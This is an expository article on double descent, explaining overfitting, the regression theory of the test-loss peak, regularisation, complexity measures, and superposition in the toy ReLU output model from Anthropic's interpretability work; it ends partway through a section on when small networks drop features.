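# Toy models of double descent and what small networks show about memorising and generalising

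## What do double descent, features and superposition mean?

Double descent is a pattern in which a machine-learning model's error on new data falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as the model grows, its training set grows or its training goes on for longer. In the textbook account, the error falls only once, and a model that grows beyond a certain size gets worse and stays worse. Theorists can derive the peak for simple methods such as linear regression. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (Kubo, Uda and Iida, 2026) reports that there is still no consensus on the mechanism in deep networks that learn from noisy data.

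One way to study double descent is to train networks so small that a person can inspect every number in them. In January 2023, researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, trained such networks on increasing amounts of data and examined what happened inside them during double descent. Understanding their results requires some terms from statistics and from interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a trained network represent.

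### Overfitting and the U-shaped curve

A neural network computes an output from an input by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training nudges these numbers, step by step, so as to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs lie from the right ones. The *training loss* is the average loss over the examples in the training set. The *test loss* is the average over fresh examples from the same source. Users care about the test loss, but the training procedure works only on the training loss, and the two can come apart. (For models that sort things into classes, researchers often report the error, meaning the share of wrong answers, in place of the loss.)

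Suppose someone measures ten points along a gently bending curve, with a small error in each measurement. A straight line underfits because it misses the bend, so it does badly on the ten points and about as badly on an eleventh. A polynomial with ten coefficients can pass through all ten points exactly, but it then fits the measurement errors too, and it often swings wildly between the points. This is *overfitting*: the model lowers its training loss by fitting quirks of its particular examples, and its test loss suffers. A curve of moderate flexibility does best on new points, so test loss plotted against the model's flexibility is U-shaped.

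Students learned from this curve to distrust a perfect fit. Yet by the 2010s practitioners were routinely training large neural networks until the training loss was close to zero, and the networks still did well on new data. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, proposed that both observations fit on one longer curve, divided at the *interpolation threshold*, the point at which a model is just able to fit its training data exactly. Below the threshold, the test loss follows the U-shaped curve. It is typically high at the threshold and falls again beyond it, often to a lower level than the bottom of the U.

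Their clearest demonstration used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a simplified two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained. The test loss peaked when the network had 10,000 adjustable coefficients, one for each image, making the model useless as a classifier. With more coefficients it recovered and eventually beat the best of the smaller models. An ordinary two-layer network behaved similarly. With 4,000 images and ten classes of digit, its threshold was 40,000 parameters, or a hidden layer of only about fifty units.

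The same recovery can happen with a polynomial. In an example from the Windows on Theory blog post *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a polynomial of degree 1000 still passes through every training point but stays quite close to the true curve in between. A model that can barely fit the data does worse than one with more flexibility than it needs, for reasons that linear regression makes precise.

### An older finding with a new name

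Belkin and colleagues introduced the name "double descent" in a 2019 journal paper. They suggested two reasons why the shape might have gone unnoticed for so long. Classical statistics mostly worked with a small, fixed set of input variables, so nobody pushed a model past the threshold. People who used richer models nearly always added regularisation, a pressure towards simpler solutions, which flattens the peak.

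Some researchers had already noticed double descent. Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020), in *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, a letter to the same journal, pointed to a 1989 experiment in which Vallet and colleagues observed it in a linear method on artificial data. Opper and colleagues gave a first theoretical result in 1990, and Duin found similar curves on real data in 2000. Much of this early work came from statistical physics, where researchers often plotted error against the ratio of training examples to parameters, with error peaking at a ratio of one. This choice of axis matters here because adding data and removing parameters both move a model in the same direction along it.

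So double descent is not specific to neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) shows it in both a deep image-recognition network and a linear model. Not every method has it, however. Loog and colleagues note that in Duin's experiments a linear support vector machine, another standard classifier, improved throughout. The work of 2018 and 2019 showed double descent more broadly and brought the recognition that the peak was related to modern practice.

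### Model size, training time and dataset size

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) showed double descent along three axes in the kinds of deep networks people used at the time.

Belkin and colleagues had studied how test error changes with model size. Nakkiran and colleagues trained a standard image network at many different widths on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, after giving 15% of the training pictures random wrong labels. As the width increased, the test error fell, rose around the point where the network could just fit the training set, and fell again. These wrong labels, known as label noise, make the peak much easier to see. Without label noise, the test error on CIFAR-10 showed only a plateau, but it still peaked on a harder set of photographs with a hundred classes and on translation between languages.

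Training time works in a similar way, because a network that trains for longer can fit more examples. In a recent case, Kubo and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10 with 30% of the labels wrong. For the first 100 passes through the data, the largest network learned only the correctly labelled pictures. It then began to fit the wrong labels too, and its test loss rose. After about 7,000 passes, when it fitted the wrong labels well, its test loss began to fall again. The two smaller networks also eventually fitted the wrong labels, but neither showed a second descent, so a near-perfect fit to the training data is not enough to cause one.

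To cover all the axes with one measure, Nakkiran and colleagues defined the *effective model complexity* of a training procedure as the largest number of examples on which it reaches, on average, a training error close to zero. They took "close to zero" to mean at most 0.1, but admitted having no principled reason for that figure. Effective model complexity depends on the whole procedure, including how long training lasts, and not just on the number of parameters. The interpolation threshold is the point where this complexity equals the number of training examples. They hypothesised that more complexity lowers test error well below and well above the threshold, but may raise it in a band around the threshold. They could not say in general how wide the band is.

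Dataset size is central to the rest of the subject, and varying it has the strangest consequence, which is that adding data can make a model worse for a while. A model of fixed size fits a small dataset with room to spare. As examples are added, it reaches a threshold where it can only just fit them all, and beyond that it no longer can. A growing model crosses this threshold in the opposite direction. If test loss peaks at the threshold, it must rise as the dataset grows towards that size.

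More training data can raise a model's test loss even in a realistic setting, contrary to a view shared by classical statisticians and deep learning practitioners. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to translate from German into English, using either 4,000 or 18,000 training samples. More data generally lowered the curve of test loss against model size, but it also moved the peak towards larger models, since a larger training set takes a larger model to fit. Most model sizes had a lower test loss with more data, but for some intermediate sizes the shift in the peak outweighed the general reduction, and a model trained on 4.5 times as much data had a *higher* test loss. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) describes the same effect in a linear model of fixed size, so it does not require a deep network.

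The peak in test loss may not often cause trouble in practice, because many practitioners use early stopping, which means ending the training when performance on held-out data is at its best. Most of the peaks then disappear, and Nakkiran and colleagues never saw extra data do harm when they stopped at the best moment. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) argues that double descent is largely irrelevant to practice, partly because it generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with scale. That is a fair reason not to treat the peak as a hazard, but a weaker reason to dismiss it as a clue, since a test loss that rises and then falls as data is added suggests that the model is changing how it handles its examples.

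### Features as directions

Two networks with the same test loss may work in quite different ways, so loss curves alone are not enough to explain how a network works. We also need to look at its *hidden vectors*, the lists of numbers it computes between its input and its output. The length of such a list is the number of hidden dimensions. A list of two numbers marks a point in a plane, and a list of three marks a point in ordinary space. A list of several thousand marks a point in a space that nobody can picture, but the same geometry applies.

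A *feature* is a property of the input that recurs across examples, such as a curved edge in a photograph or the mention of a particular famous person in a text. The word is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, an earlier paper from Anthropic, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, but that lets in arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, but then a network could never discover a feature that people had missed. They used the third, which defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single entry of the hidden vector). They conceded that this is slightly circular.

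Many researchers in interpretability suppose that a network represents a feature as a direction in the space of hidden vectors. The stronger the feature in the input, the further the hidden vector extends in that direction, and when several features are present, their contributions add up. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that stand for words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", as though one direction stood for gender and another for royalty. The hypothesis may not cover every feature, since *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) cites recent findings of meaningful features whose geometry is more complicated than a single direction.

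### Five directions in a plane

In *superposition*, a network stores more features than it has hidden dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap. If each direction were at right angles to all the others, the network could store only as many features as it has hidden dimensions.

A hidden vector with two entries can be drawn on a sheet of paper. Two features could each have their own axis. Five features can share the same space if each is represented by an arrow from the centre, with all five arrows equal in length and spaced 72 degrees apart. The reading for a feature is how far the hidden vector reaches along that feature's arrow. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, its own arrow gives a reading of 1. The two neighbouring arrows give about 0.31 and the two on the far side give about −0.81, although none of those four features is present. These false readings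 are called interference. Subtracting a small amount from every reading and then setting negative results to zero removes most of it.

The filter fails when features occur together. Suppose the first and third features are both present at strength 1. They each read only 0.19, because each pulls the hidden vector away from the other, while the second feature, which lies between them and is absent, reads 0.62. The network would wrongly detect the second feature and miss the other two. So superposition is useful only if features are *sparse*, meaning that each is absent from most examples and two rarely occur together. Elhage and colleagues saw this trade-off in a network with five features and two hidden dimensions. When every feature was nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as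 a pentagon.

A plane leaves very little room for superposition. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network with many dimensions could in principle store far more features than it has dimensions, with only slight interference. Superposition would also explain why some single neurons respond to several unrelated things, a long-standing problem in interpretability. In the pentagon, neither of the hidden vector's two entries belongs to any one feature, so anyone who studied one entry alone would find several features mixed together.

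### Toy models, and the question of 2023

Checking this in a large network is difficult because nobody has an independent list of the features it ought to contain. A *toy model* avoids this problem because it is small enough to inspect completely and its data come from a process that the experimenter wrote. Elhage and colleagues made up inputs in which each entry is a feature, chose how often each feature would be absent, and trained a small network to compress the inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct them. They could then compare the network's arrangement of directions with the features they had put into the data.

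The drawback is that the experimenter invents the ground truth. Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise presents the toy picture as a conceptual map rather than a theorem about every layer of every model.

The 2022 experiments also left out overfitting. The supply of training examples was in effect unlimited, so the network could improve only by learning the features, not by memorising particular examples. Real training sets are finite, and language models can reproduce some passages from theirs word for word. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, Anthropic, January 2023) starts from that fact. A network could memorise passages by setting one neuron aside for each, but this would be extremely inefficient. Superposition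 seemed likely to need fewer neurons, since two different passages never occur at the same time and so cannot interfere as two features can. Henighan and colleagues therefore trained the 2022 toy network on a limited number of examples and examined its hidden vectors to find out what an overfitted network represents.

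## Why does test error peak where a model can only just fit its data?

Linear regression is about the simplest model with a double descent, and its peak follows from a short calculation. The model multiplies each of p input values by a weight and adds up the results. Least-squares training on T examples chooses the weights that minimise the total squared gap between the model's outputs and the labels, the answers that come with the examples. With more examples than weights, one choice is best, and it usually leaves some training loss. With fewer examples than weights, infinitely many choices fit every label exactly, and the usual rule is to pick the *minimum-norm* solution, the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum. This rule is less arbitrary than it sounds, because gradient descent, the standard method of training in small steps that reduce the loss, ends at the same solution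 if all the weights start at zero (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019, *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*).

The interpolation threshold lies at T = p, where there are just enough weights to fit the examples.

### A direction that the data barely cover

Suppose a model has two weights, one for each input value, and the right answer is always the first value. The correct weights are then 1 and 0. The first training input is (1, 0), with label 1. The minimum-norm solution that fits this example is also 1 and 0, so it happens to be correct.

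We now add a second example with input (1, 0.1). Its label should be 1, but a measurement error makes it 1.5. The only weights that fit both examples are 1 and 5, because the second weight is multiplied by 0.1 and must produce the whole extra 0.5. For the new input (1, 1), the model now outputs 6 instead of the correct answer, 1, which it gave before we added the second example.

The modest measurement error had such a large effect because the two training inputs hardly differ along the second axis, so fitting the 0.5 gap between their labels required a huge weight on that axis. Further examples with larger values on that axis would pull the weight back towards 0.

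The same thing happens with any number of weights. After a suitable rotation of the axes, least squares estimates the weight for each direction separately. The expected squared error in a direction's weight is σ²/v, where σ² is the variance of the label noise and v is the sum of the squared positions of the training inputs along that direction. When new inputs vary as much along this direction as along any other, all of that error carries over into the predictions.

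When there are far more examples than weights, v is roughly T in every direction and the errors are tiny. As T falls towards p, v gets close to zero in a few directions, where σ²/v becomes enormous. When T is below p, some directions have no data. The minimum-norm solution gives them a weight of zero, so the model misses any signal there but also fits no noise. As T falls further, v moves away from zero in the directions the examples do cover, because a few random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, and none is close to a combination of the rest. The error therefore peaks around T = p, where the examples cover all or nearly all directions, but some only barely.

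### The size of the peak

Hastie and colleagues derive the error for *isotropic* inputs, whose values are independent of one another and have the same variance (here 1). Write γ for p/T and r² for the sum of the squared true weights, which measures the strength of the signal. The excess error is the expected squared gap between the model's prediction and the noiseless right answer. As p and T grow in a fixed ratio, it approaches

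- σ²γ/(1−γ) when γ is below 1, so that there are more examples than weights;
- r²(1−1/γ) + σ²/(γ−1) when γ is above 1, so that there are fewer.

The r² term is the error from losing the signal in directions that the examples don't span. T random examples span a fraction T/p, or 1/γ, of the space's dimensions. The σ² terms are the error from fitting noise, and both grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

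For a model with p = 100, r² = 1 and σ² = 0.25, the formulas give these values:

| Training examples (T) | γ | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 90 | 1.11 | 2.35 |
| 110 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

(The test loss is higher than these figures by σ², since fresh labels are noisy too.)

A model that always answers zero would have an excess error of 1. The trained model does slightly better than that with a few examples, and its error reaches a first minimum at 50 examples (T = 50). Between 75 and 125 examples, it does worse than always answering zero, and it needs about 133 to get back to the error it had with 50. The weights grow with the error. At 110 examples, the sum of their squares averages about 3.5, compared with a true value of 1.

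One badly covered direction can account for much of this. At 110 examples, v averages 110, but for the worst direction it is typically below 1. That direction alone then adds more than 0.25 to the excess error, more than all hundred directions together add at T = 200.

These formulas are exact only in the limit, but at p = 100 they are still good approximations, though least accurate near the peak. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, used statistical physics to derive related formulas and found that they matched simulations extremely well, even with tens to hundreds of examples and weights.

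### What a peak needs

A high peak requires a direction with a small v, new inputs that vary along that direction, and something in the labels that the model's weights cannot explain. Without that unexplained part, the small v has nothing to amplify. If σ² is zero in the worked case, the excess error falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 as T goes from 0 to 100, then stays at 0.

Labels can also have a part the model can't explain when every label is correct. Rocks and Mehta show that a model can overfit clean data if it cannot represent the true rule, because it then treats part of the signal as noise. Hastie and colleagues calculate the effect when some of the inputs that determine the label are hidden from the model and independent of the ones it sees. The hidden part of the signal then acts exactly like extra label noise. Suppose the labels in the worked case are clean, but the hundred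 visible inputs carry only three quarters of the signal. The missing quarter acts as σ² = 0.25, and it also keeps the error from falling below 0.25, however much data is added. The excess error is about 0.88 at 50 examples, 2.75 at 110 and 0.5 at 200. So the toy network of Henighan and colleagues can have a peak even though it learns to reproduce its own input and therefore has no label errors.

Test error can also peak away from T = p. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, tried a regression with 30 inputs, half of which had ten times the variance of the others. As the data grew, the test loss peaked near 15 examples and again at 30. Counting parameters would have predicted only the second peak. About 15 examples are just enough to cover the 15 high-variance directions, and nearly all of the signal lay in the other 15, where it could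 act like noise.

### Regularisation removes the peak

If the harm comes from huge weights in a few directions, a penalty on large weights ought to prevent it. *Ridge regression* adds such a penalty to the training loss: a constant λ times the sum of the squared weights. (In neural networks the corresponding pressure goes by the name of weight decay.) For isotropic inputs with normally distributed values, Nakkiran and Venkat's paper gives the expected cost of each direction as

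(r²λ²/p + σ²v) / (v + λ)².

The r² term is the signal lost by shrinking the weight, and the σ² term is the fitted noise. Without a penalty, λ is zero and the error is σ²/v again. The best λ is pσ²/r², whatever the number of examples, and with that value the error simplifies to σ²/(v + λ).

In the worked case the best λ is 25. A direction with v = 0.1 adds 2.5 to the excess error without the penalty and about 0.01 with it. With the penalty, no direction can add more than 0.01, the error from leaving its weight at zero, so the total can never exceed 1. In the large-scale limit, the excess error under the best penalty is 0.64 at 50 examples, 0.43 at 90, 0.35 at 110 and 0.18 at 200. The error no longer peaks, and the penalised model does better than the unpenalised one at all four sizes.

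Nakkiran and colleagues prove that for any such data, with the best λ, an additional example never raises the expected test loss, at any p and any T. The proof uses the facts that an additional example never lowers any entry in the list of v values sorted from largest to smallest, and that each direction adds less to the expected test loss as its v rises. A penalty stronger than the best one also prevents peaks, so the tuning doesn't have to be exact. They prove a similar result for growing models, where a random projection gives the model more of a fixed set of inputs as it grows.

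The guarantee does not extend to all data. Nakkiran and colleagues found a case with two possible inputs in which going from one example to two slightly raises the test loss even under the best penalty, from below 8.157 to above 8.179. One input is clean and the other, which is rare, is very noisy, so they need different penalties, but a single λ has to serve for both. For neural networks the evidence is experimental. On CIFAR-100, the harder photograph collection with a hundred classes, small image networks showed a peak with little or no weight decay. Their error was "largely monotonic" in model size when each size had its own best setting, and no single setting was best for all sizes.

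### Is the second descent a matter of counting?

The worked case varied the number of examples, but most plots of double descent vary the size of the model. In the plain isotropic case, the error falls again as the model grows past the threshold, but no model there has a lower error than the best one below the threshold. Hastie and colleagues get a better result when a small number of hidden variables, 20 in their simulations, drive both the inputs and the labels. Each additional input is then another noisy measurement of the same variables, so the noise averages out as inputs are added, and the error keeps falling however large the model becomes.

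Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, argue that in regression, decision trees and boosting (a method that adds trees one after another, each correcting the last) the second descent comes from a change in what the horizontal axis measures. In the simplest example, decision trees, Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree until it could grow no further, then added parameters by averaging over more trees. Plotted separately, neither step gives a double descent. The error is U-shaped or falls as leaves are added, and it only falls as trees are added. The peak occurs where the experimenters switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove it by switching earlier.

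Curth and colleagues show that regression has two ways of adding parameters. When the number of inputs, p, is larger than the number of training examples, T, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. It first combines the p inputs into T composite features without looking at the labels, then fits T weights to those features by ordinary least squares. The labels therefore never determine more than T weights, and extra inputs only improve the composites. Test error follows the classical U as the number of fitted composites grows, but falls steadily as surplus inputs are added. By alternating between the two, Curth and colleagues produced curves with several peaks, some of them well past p = T. They also proposed a measure of how many parameters a model effectively uses on new inputs. This number does not increase beyond p = T, and test error plotted against it is U-shaped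 again.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* raises the same concern that a raw parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity in non-linear models. But it is hard to agree on a better measure. In *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, Allerbo and Schön (2026) object that the effective parameter count of Curth and colleagues depends implicitly on the test error, so it could never show double descent.

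Allerbo and Schön's alternative is the squared sine of the angle between the *feature vectors* of two random inputs, averaged over many pairs. A feature vector is the list of values to which a model applies its weights. If all the vectors point the same way, the measure is 0, and the model can do little more than output a constant. The measure is 1 when they are all at right angles, so that fitting one input doesn't constrain the output for another. For networks whose features change during training, they replace the features with the sensitivity of the output to each weight. They then average the measure over the training run, counting the steps that reduced the loss most more heavily.

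Allerbo and Schön then repeated the experiments of Belkin and colleagues. Regression on fixed random features and random forests (averages of many trees) still showed double descent when error was plotted against the new measure of complexity. Neural networks and boosting did not, because the larger models eventually became less complex by this measure. Allerbo and Schön also found a flaw in the best-known neural network result, on handwritten digits. Below the threshold, Belkin and colleagues had started each network from the trained weights of the next smaller one, but above it they had used random starting weights. The second descent begins exactly where the procedure changes, so it may be an artefact. On colour photographs, with random starting weights throughout, Allerbo and Schön still found double descent when they plotted error against the number of hidden units, but not against their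 measure of complexity.

So the two papers agree about boosting and disagree about forests and regression. Part of the disagreement is about how to define complexity, a choice that doesn't change any model's error. Curth and colleagues count what a fitted function uses, while Allerbo and Schön measure what a model could fit, which a ridge penalty doesn't change.

The dispute also matters much less when the dataset grows than when the model does. If p stays fixed and T increases, the horizontal axis counts examples, so it doesn't depend on a definition of complexity. The worked regression has a complexity of 0.99 at every value of T by Allerbo and Schön's measure, yet its error more than triples between 50 and 110 examples.

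### The cost of settling on one fit

*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) applies some of this reasoning to deep networks. A model that assigns probabilities to possible answers can also compress a list of answers, and its loss is the length of the code. Compression theory studies how much longer a code becomes when its designer has seen only some data and does not know the source that produced it. Cheng and Spiegel use this comparison to derive a four-term upper bound on the excess test loss.

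One term is the mismatch between the true source and the closest source the model can represent. Another is the unavoidable loss from not knowing the parameters in advance. This term never shrinks as the range of possible models widens, so it cannot produce a second descent. A third is the loss from an imperfect choice of *prior*, the initial weighting of the possible parameter settings. The last is the gap between using the single best-fitting setting and averaging the predictions of all plausible settings, as Bayesian statistics recommends.

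Cheng and Spiegel suspected that the last term causes the peak and tested this on image networks of different widths. With 20% of the labels replaced at random, individually trained networks had the usual peak in test loss, but an approximate Bayesian average built from eight randomised training runs had no pronounced peak. They then made all the labels random. This sets the mismatch term to zero, because a network can represent the correct answer by giving each of the ten classes a probability of one tenth. That answer has a loss of 2.303 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Near the threshold, individual networks had a mean loss of 8.659 nats, while the loss of the approximate Bayesian average stayed at 2.303.

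Regression has a close parallel. If we assume beforehand that the true weights are normally distributed with an expected total square of r², averaging over all plausible weights gives the same predictions as ridge regression with the best λ. In that case, removing the peak by averaging is equivalent to removing it with a penalty. Cheng and Spiegel give evidence that something similar happens in networks that learn their own features. Their evidence is incomplete because the theorem gives an upper bound on the loss and not a formula for it, the Bayesian average is approximate, and with 20% noise they could not rule out a contribution from the mismatch term. They call the gap "a major contributor" to the peak, which seems about right.

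### Features that never change

Regression explains where the peak comes from and how high it is only for models whose features are fixed before training. Hastie and colleagues describe the features in their analysis as "not learned, but observed", and warn that learning them could change the behavior significantly. Their results carry over most directly to very wide networks that fit their data while their features barely change, which Huang and Deng (2026) call the "lazy" regime in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*.

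The regression model in the worked case has the same hundred inputs whether it is trained on 10 examples or 1,000, and training changes only their weights. Training a network with a hidden layer can also change which directions the network uses and what they represent. Regression has no hidden vectors, so it cannot show whether a network represents its data differently on the two sides of the peak.

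## How does a small network divide its dimensions among features when data are unlimited?

Elhage and colleagues introduced the ReLU output model, a toy network, in 2022. It is only slightly more complicated than a regression, but it has a hidden vector, and training determines what that vector stores. With unlimited data, the network can only use its hidden dimensions for features, and how it divides them among features is the baseline for the later experiments with few examples.

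### From sparse input to reconstruction

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is 0 with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, which is the feature's strength in that example. The network processes the input in three steps.

1. It multiplies x by a table of weights, W, with m rows and n columns, to get the hidden vector h = Wx. Column i of the table, wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The hidden vector is therefore the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. Since m is smaller than n, this step compresses the input.
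2. It takes a reading for each feature by multiplying h by that feature's direction. The n readings together are Wᵀh, where Wᵀ, the transpose, is W with its rows and columns exchanged.
3. It adds a constant, the *bias* bᵢ, to each reading and replaces negative results with zero. Replacing negative numbers with zero is called ReLU, short for rectified linear unit.

The network reconstructs its input x as x' = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). It was designed to use the same matrix W to compress the input and, transposed, to reconstruct it, so that it is clear which direction belongs to which feature. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x' and x, summed over the features. The experimenter can weight some features more heavily in this sum.

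Without the ReLU, the network would be linear, and any overlap between two directions would add to the loss. Superposition would therefore never help, and the best the network could do would be to keep the m most important features and drop the others.

### What the bias filters out

Suppose only feature i is present, at strength x. Its reading before the ReLU is ‖wᵢ‖²x + bᵢ, where ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of its arrow. The reading for an absent feature j is (wⱼ·wᵢ)x + bⱼ. If the two arrows are more than 90 degrees apart, their dot product is negative and the ReLU removes the interference without help from the bias, so a negative bias is needed only when the dot product is positive.

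When a feature is present at strength x in a pentagon of arrows of length 1, each of its two neighbours gives a false reading of 0.31x. Averaged over all strengths from 0 to 1, these false readings add 0.064 to the squared error whenever a feature occurs, compared with 0.333 for dropping the feature altogether. A bias of −0.45, with arrows 20% longer to compensate, removes the false readings and still gives the right answer at strength 1. But it reduces the reading for a feature at strength 0.5 to 0.28, and for any feature weaker than 0.31 to zero, so the average squared error is still 0.032. A milder bias of about −0.28 lowers the error to 0.016 because it distorts the true readings less, though it lets a few false ones through. Elhage and colleagues also found a slight negative bias in their trained pentagons, with the lengths of the arrows adjusted to compensate.

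### Why rare features can share cheaply

The simplest case of sharing has two features and one hidden dimension. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present. The network can use the whole dimension for one feature and drop the other. Its best output for the dropped feature is a constant, the average value p/2, and the expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4.

Alternatively, it can store the features as an *antipodal pair*, with arrows of length 1 that point in opposite directions. The network perfectly recovers a feature that occurs alone, because the other's reading is negative. If both occur, they partly cancel, so the weaker one reads zero and the stronger one reads only the difference between them. The error then averages 1/3, but both features occur together only with probability p², so the expected error is p²/3.

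When each feature is present 90% of the time, making two features share a dimension gives a loss of 0.27, while dropping one gives 0.10. When each is present 10% of the time, sharing gives 0.003 and dropping gives 0.03. Sharing gives the lower loss whenever the probability p that a feature is present is below 4/7. Its relative advantage grows as features become rarer, because a dropped feature causes an error every time it occurs, while a shared dimension causes one only when both features occur together.

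### A feature's share of a dimension

To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its *dimensionality*:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is the arrow wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including feature i itself. The numerator measures how strongly the network represents the feature, and the denominator measures how far all the features together extend along its direction. With arrows of length 1:

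- A feature with its own axis has D = 1, because no other arrow extends along that axis.
- In an antipodal pair, the partner adds 1 to the denominator, so D = 1/(1+1) = 1/2.
- In a regular pentagon, the two neighbours add 0.095 each and the two far arrows 0.655 each. The denominator is 2.5 and D = 2/5.

A dropped feature, whose arrow has length zero, has D = 0. When the arrows use the space efficiently, the dimensionalities add up to m. In the pentagon, for example, five features with D = 2/5 each add up to 2.

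In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, the features' dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions as sparsity varied. Besides 1/2 and 2/5, these included 2/3 (three features arranged as a triangle), 3/4 (four features arranged as a tetrahedron) and 3/8 (eight features in three dimensions). The network divided its 30 dimensions into small subspaces at right angles to one another, each containing one such arrangement, and features in different subspaces did not interfere. Antipodal pairs dominated over a wide range of sparsity. Elhage and colleagues thought some of this geometry seemed "too elegant to be true" and was probably partly a peculiarity of the toy model.

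They also varied how often one of the five features in a pentagon occurred. When it occurred more often, the other features' arrows moved away from its arrow, leaving it more room. When it became rare enough, the pentagon abruptly changed into two antipodal pairs, and the rare feature's arrow shrank to zero.

### Benefit against interference

A feature can get a whole dimension, a fraction of one, or nothing. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) explain the division as a problem of allocating a limited number of dimensions. They call a feature's dimensionality its "capacity", although that word more often means the amount of information a model can store.

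The features' dimensionalities can add up to at most m, the number of hidden dimensions. If giving a feature a larger share never raises the loss, the best network uses all m dimensions. At the best division, moving a small amount of dimension from one feature to another doesn't lower the loss, so a small increase in share must reduce the loss at the same rate for every feature with a fractional share. A feature gets a full dimension if a further increase would still reduce the loss faster than this common rate, and none if even the first small increase would reduce it more slowly. Fractional shares therefore depend on diminishing returns. If each increase in a feature's share reduced the loss by more than the last, the best division would give each feature either a full dimension or none.

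Scherlis and colleagues solved one case exactly. Their network squares its hidden values instead of applying a ReLU, and it has to output a single number, a weighted sum of the squared features. If each feature has mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ(‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where vᵢ is the importance of feature i and k is the average fourth power of a feature's value. The first sum shrinks as the network represents each feature at its proper strength, which is the benefit. The second is the interference from overlapping arrows. For features that take values spread evenly around zero when present, k = 1.8/p, so rarer features increase the weight on the benefit and leave the weight on interference unchanged.

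Features never share a dimension when k is 3 or less, which corresponds to each feature being present at least 60% of the time (p ≥ 0.6). Suppose a network has three dimensions for six features, five with importance 1 and a sixth whose importance varies. At p = 0.6, the sixth feature goes from no dimension to a whole one as its importance passes 1. At p = 0.1, it gets no dimension below an importance of about 0.18 and a whole one above about 2.1. Its share rises smoothly between those values, reaching half a dimension at importance 1, where all six features get equal shares.

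Experiments with ReLU and other activation functions gave the same three outcomes, but how the features are arranged geometrically depends on the network. In the network that squares its hidden values, all the features that share dimensions form one large group, where each may overlap with many others. The ReLU output model tends to form small separate groups, and a feature's share of a dimension stays close to 1/2 over a wide range of importance and sparsity.

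The two networks also differ when there are far more identical features than dimensions. The exact solution divides the m dimensions equally among the n sparse features, so each gets m/n of a dimension, however small that is. The ReLU output model may instead leave most of the features unrepresented.

### From partial to full representation

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the ReLU output model at many widths m (the number of hidden dimensions) to find out when it drops features. Their main experiment used 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features, of which an average of Ē = 50 were present in each example. When present, a feature had a strength between 0 and 2. All arrows started at length 1 in random directions. Training lasted 30,000 steps, with a fresh batch of 10,000 examples at each step and no weight decay.

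In narrow networks, the features split into two groups. The arrows in one group ended with lengths close to 1, while those in the other shrank almost to zero. The biases split in the same way. The first group grew with width until it contained every feature and all the arrows had nearly the same length. Guo and colleagues call the two situations partial and full representation, and define the critical width m* as the smallest width at which only one group remains.

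To count the represented features without choosing a cut-off, they used the *participation ratio*:

r = (Σᵢ‖wᵢ‖²)² / Σᵢ‖wᵢ‖⁴

If 300 arrows have the same length and the rest have length zero, r is exactly 300. Arrows with lengths close to zero add almost nothing to r. At every width tested, r was larger than m, so even the narrow networks used superposition, although they also dropped features. The fraction r/n rose to 1 without a jump.

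Comparing two sources of error explains the transition. A dropped feature causes an error only when it is present, so its expected squared error is about (v̄² + σ²)Ē/n, where v̄ and σ² are the mean and variance of its strength when present. This error doesn't depend on the width.

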